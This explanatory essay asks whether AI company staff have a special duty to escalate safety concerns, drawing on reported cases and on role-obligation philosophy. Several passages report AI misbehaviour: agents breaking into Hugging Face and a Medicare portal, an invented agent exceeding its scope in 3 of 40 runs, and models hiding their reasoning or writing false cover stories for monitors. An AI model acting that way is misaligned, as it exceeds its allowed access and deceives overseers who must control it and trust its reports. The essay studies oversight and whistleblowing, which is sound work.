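# Do AI researchers have a special duty to raise safety concerns?

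## What is a duty to escalate, and who in an AI company might have one?

Escalating a concern means passing it to someone with more authority to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A duty to escalate is a moral requirement to do so. Writers on professional ethics have long asked whether engineers, doctors and soldiers have such duties. The question now also concerns staff at frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

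Frontier developers test their models before releasing them, and much of what they find stays inside the company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers an imagined US government project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work). She points out that harm can start before a model is released, because a thief could steal a model used only internally or the developer's own staff could misuse it. She expects the technical teams who work directly with the models to learn of such risks first, so everyone with authority over the project depends on those teams to report them. Private developers are in much the same position. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who think that human control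 is falling behind the power of the models.

A duty to escalate is narrower than a duty to prevent harm. The person who has it must get the information to someone who can act on it, in a form they can use, but the recipient decides whether the release goes ahead. She can therefore escalate on weaker evidence than she would need to block a release. Blocking a release on weak evidence is drastic, whereas passing that evidence on, labelled as weak, may take a senior colleague an hour to read. Escalating too much still carries a risk, because an officer who receives fifty unsorted worries a week may miss a serious one.

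### The steps of escalation

In a company with working channels, a concern usually climbs in this order:

1. A colleague or the person's own manager, who can check the finding, extend a test or pass the matter on.
2. The safety team, meaning the staff who assess a model's dangers and recommend safeguards.
3. A designated senior officer with personal responsibility for safety. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Officer.
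4. The board of directors or one of its committees, which can overrule management.
5. A regulator or another government body, which may have legal powers to investigate and to demand repairs.
6. The public, usually through a journalist.

Steps one to four are internal escalation. Taking a concern to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public is external disclosure. The public is a slightly odd choice for the top of the list, because it has no authority over a release. Publicity works indirectly, since it can prompt customers, investors and legislators to put pressure on the company.

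Any of these steps can fail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how they can fail for outside evaluators who find a problem at a developer, and most of this applies to employees too. A single senior officer may have reasons to play down a difficult finding, or may have too little standing with the board to push through an expensive remedy. A board helps only if it is independent enough to disagree with management and has the power to compel action, and someone must first decide how serious a concern has to be before it goes to the board. A government body can act when the company won't, but developers may be less willing to let evaluators in if the evaluators might report to government. Charnock and colleagues favour going to the senior officer first, then to the board or another oversight body for serious or unresolved concerns, and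 to government in exceptional cases.

Some developers have not published any such steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' documents on managing severe risks, gives one company 0% both for its escalation procedures and for having an executive risk officer, because its framework mentions neither. The company may have an unwritten procedure, but a new employee with a concern would still have to find out what it is.

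Escalating one step at a time may also be too slow in an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests borrowing from CRITIC, a system that US agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. As of 1979, the system sent each warning to all its recipients at once and gave it priority over less urgent messages. A declassified CIA history credits the system with cutting the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour within its first year. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a dissent channel for technical staff that would have to resolve complaints as well as record them, with a surrogate to speak for dissenters so that they can stay anonymous.

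### Raising a concern, refusing, resigning and disclosing

A worried employee has several options, which people often confuse. Raising a concern gives information to somebody who can use it, and the employee stays in her job. Refusing to take part means she stops doing the work she objects to, but unless she explains why to someone with authority, nobody who could fix the problem learns of it. Resigning can leave the company worse informed, since it loses a person who understood the danger. External disclosure bypasses the company and gives the information to people outside it.

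One person may do all of these within a month. She may also escalate a finding and keep working on the model that worries her. Refusal and resignation can be right or wrong in themselves, but neither fulfills a duty to escalate unless she also reports her concern.

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses serious wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Some writers count reports to a company's own board as whistleblowing, while others use the word only for reports made outside the company.

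### Who knows what in a frontier developer

Inside these companies, first-hand knowledge and authority tend to run in opposite directions.

A capabilities researcher works on making models more capable. She knows how her team trained a model and which of its new skills surprised them, and she learns a lot in conversation, but she may never see the results of the safety tests.

A safety researcher's work is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of models. One who runs pre-release tests sees the raw record of what a model did and knows how much the tests leave out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's pre-release tests as measuring proxies for danger. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use, and it makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.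 Such a judgment can depend on details that only the tester has, such as which runs she discarded and why. OpenAI also lists employee escalation, alongside automated monitoring and user feedback, among the ways it may detect a safety incident.

The tester's manager usually works from summaries. He knows less than she does about any single run but more about the context, such as the release schedule and what other testers have found. He may know of an innocent explanation that she hasn't heard. He may also write the only account of her work that anyone above him reads.

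The senior officer responsible for safety sees finished assessments. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, and receives reports of possible breaches. Access to information also varies among more junior staff. Anthropic used to promise all staff with regular clearance the unredacted text of its Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models. Since July 2026 it has promised the full text to at least 200 of them and a minimally redacted version to the rest.

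OpenAI divides the work differently. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. This arrangement may change, since OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

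Directors have the most authority in the company and probably the least direct knowledge. OpenAI (2025) gives its board's Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns, but that power is of little use if the committee hasn't heard about them. Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and prompt notice when a report proves sound and involves a material safety risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receives regular briefings. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the board and the Trust must both give their approval when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what other developers' models already create. A worrying test result could still be left out of the quarterly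 updates if nobody reports it as a possible breach of the policy.

Outside evaluators have only recently begun working inside AI companies. In March 2026 an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about, and that Anthropic fixed one of them, a bug that left some agent activity unmonitored, in less than 24 hours. That summer METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI has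 since signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators may get access to source code, training data, model versions saved during training, and the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Charnock and colleagues also note that when outside evaluators work on site, staff may let slip concerns they have never raised with management. Or they may start to censor themselves, or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see.

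### Kinds of duty and kinds of failing

Whether any of these people has a special duty depends on where the duty comes from. A role obligation is a moral requirement that comes with a position, such as a lifeguard's duty to watch the water. A natural duty applies to everyone, whatever their position. A civic duty comes with membership in a political community, such as the duty to serve on a jury.

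The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* illustrates natural duty with a poisoned drink. A man at a bar knows that someone has poisoned a nearby customer's drink, so he must warn her. He owes her this warning even if no job, promise or relationship requires it. He can help because he is sitting nearby and knows about the poison, but anyone else in his position would have the same duty.

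A safety researcher who finds something alarming is in much the same position as the man at the bar. If her knowledge alone explains why she must speak, then her job matters only because it gave her that knowledge, and a cleaner who read and understood the same log would have an equally strong duty. Anyone who believes in a special duty has to show that the job itself adds something. It might make the duty stronger, or extend it to looking for dangers, as if the man had to go round the bar checking glasses. Philosophers disagree about whether a job can do this.

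Assigning blame for silence also requires distinguishing three kinds of failing. A role failing is conduct that falls short of what a position requires of anyone who holds it. A personal failing is conduct that shows a fault in someone's judgment, motives or character. An organisational failing is a defect in an organisation's structure, incentives or channels that stops concerns from reaching those who could act. A single silence can involve all three. For example, a tester might leave a bad result out of a required report to protect her bonus, in a company where nobody reads the reports.

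### An invented case: 3 runs in 40

The following case is invented but realistic. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* refers to recent incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step computer tasks with little supervision) bypassed security controls and acted beyond their assigned tasks.

A frontier developer plans to release a new agent in nine days. A safety researcher puts the agent through 40 test runs, each with a stated limit on what it may do. In 3 runs, the agent exceeds that limit. She tells her manager, who says she should retest after launch.

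Three people besides her have some information about the runs. A capabilities researcher heard about them at lunch but has not seen the logs. The manager has the researcher's account and the release schedule. Management has told a director only that testing is complete, so he has no reason to ask questions.

Nobody yet knows how serious the three runs are. The agent may have opened a harmless file next to the one it needed, or it may have begun to work around a safeguard.

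The likelihood of a repeat is just as unclear. The agent left its scope in three of 40 test runs, or 7.5%. If those runs were a fair sample of ordinary use, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6% to about 20%, and even at the low end an agent that handled 10,000 tasks a day would leave its scope about 160 times a day. But test runs are seldom a fair sample. Testers set up awkward situations on purpose, which can make the fault look more common than it is, and the agent will meet conditions in use that no tester thought of, which can make the fault look rarer than it is.

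The researcher also doesn't know whether someone else has reported the problem. Another tester may have found the same fault and taken it to the senior officer, who may have looked into it and judged it minor. Or the only people who have heard about it may be her manager and some colleagues at lunch. This is the easiest of her uncertainties to resolve, since she could ask the senior officer in a short message, which would itself be an escalation.

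## What have AI company staff done with their concerns?

The tester in the invented case has told only her manager. Between 2023 and late 2026, real employees of frontier developers took concerns to managers, directors, outside evaluators and the public, and some of them lost their jobs or gave up a lot of money. The table sorts the best-known cases by the furthest step the employees or the company took. People in the lower rows may have tried the earlier steps first.

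| Furthest step | Case |
|---|---|
| Management | OpenAI staff who worried about the account of the later Tumbler Ridge attacker, 2025 |
| The board | Ilya Sutskever's memo on OpenAI's chief executive, 2023 |
| Government | OpenAI's report that its agent had got into an Australian Medicare portal, 2026 |
| The public, from people still in their jobs | The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026; the anonymous sources of an Axios report, November 2026 |
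| The public, from people who had left | Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024; Zoë Hitzig and Mrinank Sharma, February 2026; Jacob Coxon, September 2026; David Robinson, October 2026; three researchers whom OpenAI had fired, October 2026 |

### Tumbler Ridge and the Medicare portal

In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse monitoring flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported the following February that about a dozen employees had debated what to do, and that some had urged managers to alert the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and the company banned the account. In February 2026 the same user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

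OpenAI replied that its test for referring an account to the police was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and that this account had not met it. It contacted the police after the attack and later told Canadian officials that it had loosened the test and would now report such an account.

The employees who wanted to call the police raised their concern with people who could act on it, but those people judged the evidence too weak. We can't tell from the outcome alone whether they judged badly, because many users describe violence that they never commit, and a company that reported all of them would overwhelm the police with false alarms. Unlike in the other cases here, the danger came from a user, not the model.

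In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, a delay of at least ten days and perhaps as many as forty. We can't tell the reason from the dates. Engineers may have been working out what the agent had done, an employee may have pressed for an earlier report and lost the argument, or perhaps nobody thought the matter urgent. Whatever the reason, the delay kept the information from the people who ran the portal, who were best placed to check it for damage.

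### Sutskever's memo to the directors

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, took his concern about Sam Altman, the chief executive, to the board, on which he also sat. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board removed Altman in November 2023.

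In October 2025, Sutskever described under oath what he had done, as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he first talked to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. One or all of them then asked him for supporting screenshots. He answered with a 52-page memo. On its first page he wrote that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. He wanted the directors to know this and thought they should fire Altman.

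He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He sent it as a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Greg Brockman, another co-founder.

Much of what Sutskever passed on was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One passage dealt with Altman's departure from an earlier job at Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. Murati had heard about it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and told Sutskever, who never asked Lightcap whether it was true.

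The part of the memo closest to AI safety had the same weakness. It concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that autumn, and the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviewed models before release. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought of the matter, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the panel, and that in hindsight he hadn't known whether Altman was for or against a review. He said that no later fact had changed his view, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He now regards second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

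The directors removed Altman but had to reverse their decision within days. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he came back. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever then tried to save the company by signing a letter calling for Altman's return. Altman got his job back, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. He thinks the board rushed the process because its members were inexperienced.

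At the trial in May 2026, Altman denied being dishonest. Murati testified that he had undermined her and had not always told the truth, which gives the memo some first-hand support. Even so, the memo was better evidence for an inquiry than for immediate dismissal. A director who received it could have interviewed Murati, Lightcap and Kwon in a day or two.

### Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter

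Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI. By his account in the New York Times, he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and put more effort into guarding against the risks of its models. He said that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it got close to AGI.

OpenAI's exit papers included a promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Departing employees who refused to sign could lose vested equity, meaning a stake in the company that they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, believing he was giving up about $1.7 million, which was most of his family's wealth.

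The journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox in May 2024. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in the papers, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

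If few former OpenAI employees criticised the company publicly before May 2024, that is weak evidence that few had criticisms, because an unknown number had signed agreements not to criticise it.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

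1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by holding back money that people have earned.
2. It will set up an anonymous process through which current and former staff can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
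4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers asked for better conditions for future warnings and disclosed no particular danger. Their fourth demand goes furthest, since it would protect people who break confidentiality, but they accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

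### Resignations and a mass letter in 2026

Two researchers resigned publicly within days of each other in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she argued that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses and relationship troubles, and that selling advertising based on those disclosures would give a company an incentive to influence users in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News, but had earlier said it was looking for sustainable sources of revenue. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, wrote in a public resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles guided its actions.

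Hitzig's essay was a more useful warning than Sharma's, which gave outsiders very little to check. Hitzig named a plan that readers could judge and that OpenAI could still drop. The two may not have spoken for their colleagues, though. Axios (2026) wrote that week that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious damage to society. The same newsletter relayed a report that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had set up to make sure that AGI benefits everyone.

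Nearly 1,400 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, according to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN report. In the letter, they asked the US government to regulate AI and slow its development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 OpenAI employees among the signers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Jasmine Wang, who signed the letter, guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10% of all staff at frontier developers, in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

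A company can hardly punish 394 people for one letter, so signing was probably safer than speaking alone. But the signers gave an opinion about the pace of the whole industry, which a regulator could not have used to inspect any particular model. If Wang's guess is right, about nine in ten employees did not sign, for reasons that could include disagreement, fear, or never having seen the letter.

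Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private. One thing that had shaken him, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports, was METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. (The article is a Wall Street Journal report that the Indian newspaper carried.)

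He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and his equity would have vested after six. He told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This answers a common charge that such warnings advertise the product, though not quite completely, since he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower. The term fits if it includes people who warn of a general danger, but he did not accuse Anthropic of wrongdoing. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He did report some first-hand observations, including that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them.

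His post drew more than 115 million views, and senior colleagues backed him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (ensuring that AI far more capable than people acts as people intend). Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Axios conceded that outsiders cannot validate such vague warnings.

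Going public also led to misreporting. CNN gave Hubinger's figure as under 10%, but he had written more than 10%. Financial Express later attributed the figure to Anthropic. By then, Hubinger had added that Anthropic's own risk report finds little chance that present models could gain that kind of power, but readers of a short news item could easily miss that qualification. An internal report would at least have reached people who could ask him what he meant.

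Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had always been open about AI's unprecedented risks and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Four days after the resignation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. According to a New York Times report in The Irish Times, between the resignation and the essay, employees at several companies urged their top executives to pause development, and Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that he would slow down if rival developers did the same.

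Coxon probably contributed to this, though it's hard to say how much. The Hugging Face break-in had alarmed researchers since July, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his own warning the day before Coxon resigned. Two people told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to pause.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, explained his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. In more than three years at the company, he had helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. He criticised OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Robinson argued that this is too dangerous once the systems can do serious harm, and that developers should work more like nuclear power plants or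 busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error cannot cause a disaster.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that his colleagues "work hard, and try to make good choices", and he did not accuse them of bad faith. OpenAI answered that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It had done both that year. Robinson's concern was how the company works between pauses, as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

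### The three researchers OpenAI fired

Around the time Robinson's essay came out, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Their case provides the most detailed record of staff trying to work through internal channels, and the two sides disagree about how to interpret nearly all of it.

They were mainly concerned about chain of thought, the text in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Safety staff read this text to catch models planning something they shouldn't. In the summer of 2026, researchers at several companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs.

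Balesni posted a link to the draft in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and he told people inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access.

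On 1 September a news site, The Information, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

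OpenAI says that the safety team members it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It also told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only in conversation, and that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Wang she had read an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She also says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies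 leaking to The Information.

Both sides agree that the researchers had raised concerns inside the company before OpenAI fired them, and that some of them used an app that OpenAI hadn't approved. These facts are compatible with either a genuine breach of the rules or a pretext, and outsiders can't tell which it was without the messages and the policies as they stood at the time. The rules may also have been unclear. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while they worked on it. By comparison, when Anthropic gave METR staff access in September, it published a rule that its employees should share information with METR, except for certain categories such as the design of its models.

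After the firings, the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, and published the letter on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang says the company's leaders told staff they strongly agreed with the letter. Soon afterwards OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, so the researchers got at least part of what they had asked for, but they did not get their jobs back.

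### The dispute over unreleased models

By November the argument had moved from the pace of AI in general to particular unreleased models. Mills reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted whether anyone could release them safely. Her sources described internal tests in which the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

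Employees disagreed about the remedy. Some thought researchers could fix the problem. Others wanted the companies to keep the strongest models for internal use, and some wanted them to stop training new models. Several said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared management would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic agreed with its critics on one point, that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company. It pointed out that it had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to improve security.

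The report has more than two dozen sources, so a few exaggerations would not discredit it. But the sources are anonymous, and readers can't tell how many of them had seen the tests, how many had heard about them from colleagues, or which executives had already received the same findings. Legislators reacted at once. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who said that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. At a congressional hearing, legislators could ask each employee what they saw and whom they told.

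### Concerns that leave no trace

All these cases became public because somebody quit, lost a job, went to the press, signed a letter or testified in court, or because something went badly wrong. They are therefore a poor sample of what staff do with their concerns. If the tester in the invented case writes to the senior officer, who has the fault repaired before launch, the system has worked, but nobody outside the company hears of it. The public knows about the bug METR found in Anthropic's monitoring only because outsiders took part and wrote about it.

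Some concerns are never raised. A researcher may decide that a strange result is probably noise, or that someone else must have reported it, and leave no record. Published cases therefore can't show what share of concerns reach someone with authority, or whether that share is rising. The growing number of public warnings in 2026 could mean that the dangers grew, that internal channels got worse, or only that speaking out became more acceptable. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, partly favours the last explanation. He told the New York Times that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist.

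After Coxon's post, one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Employees at OpenAI, Meta and Google were having similar conversations in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Everyone in such a chat may share a worry and assume that management knows about it, without anyone having told a manager.

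## Can a job change what a person morally owes?

When everyone in a group chat has the same worry about a model, any of them could raise it with a manager. If one of them tests models for a living, most people would expect her to raise it first and would blame her most if nobody did. Philosophers disagree about whether her job really gives her a greater duty to speak up and, if it does, how.

### Where the duties of a role come from

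Much of the recent debate responds to Michael Hardimon's article *Role Obligations* (1994). Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement attached to a position in an institution. The position's function determines what the requirement is, and the requirement's "normative force flows from the role", meaning that the position itself makes it binding. Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, gives citizen, sister and bus driver as examples of the positions Hardimon has in mind.

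Hardimon argued that roles people don't choose, such as being a sister or, for most people, a citizen, can carry real duties. He was opposing what he called the standard view, which holds that people acquire role obligations by signing on for a role, as a bus driver does, and that duties from unchosen roles are doubtful if they exist at all. His test is whether the person in the role would accept it on reflection, which means stepping back and asking whether people ought to fill such a role because it is meaningful, rational or good.

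The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections to this test. First, if a role binds people because it is good, their approval of it adds nothing. Second, a role's goodness doesn't seem to be enough to bind people. Suppose some neighbours start a reading group, count everyone on the west side of town as a member, and require members to attend. The group may be excellent, but a resident who never joined has no duty to attend.

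AI researchers choose their jobs, so they don't need Hardimon's test to show that they have duties at work. But an employer can add duties after a researcher has taken the job. She is then in a position a little like that of the resident on the reading group's list, though she can read the new policy and decide whether to stay.

A. John Simmons defends a revised version of the standard view. He writes that political duties must get their moral force from independent moral principles, rather than from an institution's rules alone. If the same is true of jobs, a job binds a person through what she agreed to when she took it, or through moral duties she would have anyway.

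Simmons also sets conditions on when silence counts as consent. The person must know that the situation calls for consent, how to give or withhold it, and by when, and she must be able to refuse without extraordinary harm. Someone who accepts a job offer normally meets a higher standard, since she signs a contract. But the condition about harm also casts doubt on some signed agreements, such as the exit papers that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. A promise made under that kind of pressure is weak evidence that the person freely gave up her right to speak.

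Simmons can still accept that jobs have a good deal of influence on what people owe. *All Together Now*, a paper on social conventions and everyday duties, lists him among writers who accept that conventions can settle the details of a duty. A company's procedures could therefore determine to whom a tester should report a safety concern, and how quickly. Simmons and Hardimon disagree about whether her position adds any moral force of its own.

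*All Together Now* defends a view closer to Hardimon's, on which the accepted norms of a role bind by default, much as the laws of a reasonably just state do, unless they are morally objectionable. Other moral reasons can outweigh even the norms that bind. The paper adds that such norms can normally depend only on things other people can observe, since otherwise nobody could tell who was complying, and on situations common enough for people to have developed a shared response.

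Both limits matter for AI testing. Testers could come to follow a norm of reporting every run in which an agent exceeds the limits set for it, because those runs are recorded in the logs. It would be much harder to maintain a norm of reporting whatever sincerely worries them. Testing frontier models is also such a new job that many situations have no custom to follow yet.

Sciaraffa (2011), in *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles*, argues that people who see their job as part of who they are have a weighty reason to fulfil its duties, because doing so gives their lives meaning and lets them direct their own lives. He thinks this reason becomes a moral duty when combined with the principle of fair play, the idea that people who benefit from a shared scheme should do their part in it. Identification may explain why a devoted tester stays late to rerun a test, but it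 explains less well what she owes the public, because a colleague who took the same job for the salary owes the public the same report.

### Three models of how a role changes a decision

A tester may accept that her job gives her duties but still not know what to do when those duties conflict with other reasons she has. *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell, 2025) compares three models of such conflicts.

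On the balancing model, a role adds to the reasons a person already has, and she should do whatever all her reasons together favour. The legal philosopher David Luban holds a version of this view, in which someone may break a role obligation whenever the good this does outweighs the damage to the institution's mission.

According to the shielding model, a legitimate role has its own moral code, which determines what the person in it should do and replaces ordinary moral reasons. Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant, gave the example of being asked whether the prime minister is doing a good job. A cabinet minister must say yes, an opposition spokesman must say no, and a civil servant must decline to answer. Quinlan thought it foolish to judge any of them without considering the job. But he also thought everyone must respect basic requirements such as honesty, and Russell points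 out that a complete shield would exempt people from those too.

Russell prefers the filtering model, in which a role removes some reasons from consideration and leaves others in. He takes the idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who called a reason to disregard other reasons an exclusionary reason. In Raz's example, an officer orders a soldier named Jeremy to take a tradesman's van. When a friend gives him weighty reasons to disobey, Jeremy replies that the friend may be right but that the decision isn't his to make. But Jeremy should refuse an order to torture the van's owner, because the order excludes only some of his reasons, and the reason not to torture people isn't one of them.

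### The Chalk River reactor

Russell's main test case is a real dispute over nuclear safety. On 18 November 2007 a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, shut down for routine maintenance. Inspectors from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the federal regulator, learned that the reactor's cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators, in breach of national and international standards. The commission decided to keep the reactor closed until the pumps had them.

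The reactor was also one of a handful in the world that produced medical isotopes, the radioactive materials doctors use in tens of millions of scans and cancer treatments a year. Within a few weeks the isotope shortage was worse than anyone had expected. Prime Minister Stephen Harper and Gary Lunn, the natural resources minister, pressed the commission's president, Linda Keen, to let the reactor reopen at once. She refused. She put the risk of a major failure without the generators at one in a thousand, a thousand times the risk international standards tolerated.

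Parliament then overruled her. The House of Commons voted unanimously for an emergency law to restart the reactor as early as 16 December, before the work was complete. The work finished within a few months without an accident. The lack of an accident is almost no evidence of who was right, since a reactor with a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure will very probably not fail.

During the dispute, Lunn had written to Keen that he doubted she had the "fundamental good judgment" her job required. When the letter leaked, she accused him of improper interference. The government removed her in January 2008, and Lunn said she had shown a "lack of leadership". Later that month, Keen told a parliamentary committee that her commission had no authority to take the isotopes into account. She thought Parliament was entitled to overrule her, and objected only to ministers pressing her to change a safety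 ruling.

Russell assumes for the sake of argument that Parliament weighed the matter correctly and that reopening was the better choice overall. The balancing model then implies that Keen should have reopened the reactor and was wrong even to leave the isotopes out of her thinking. Russell counts this against the model because he thinks there is no point in having an independent regulator who decides everything as a politician would.

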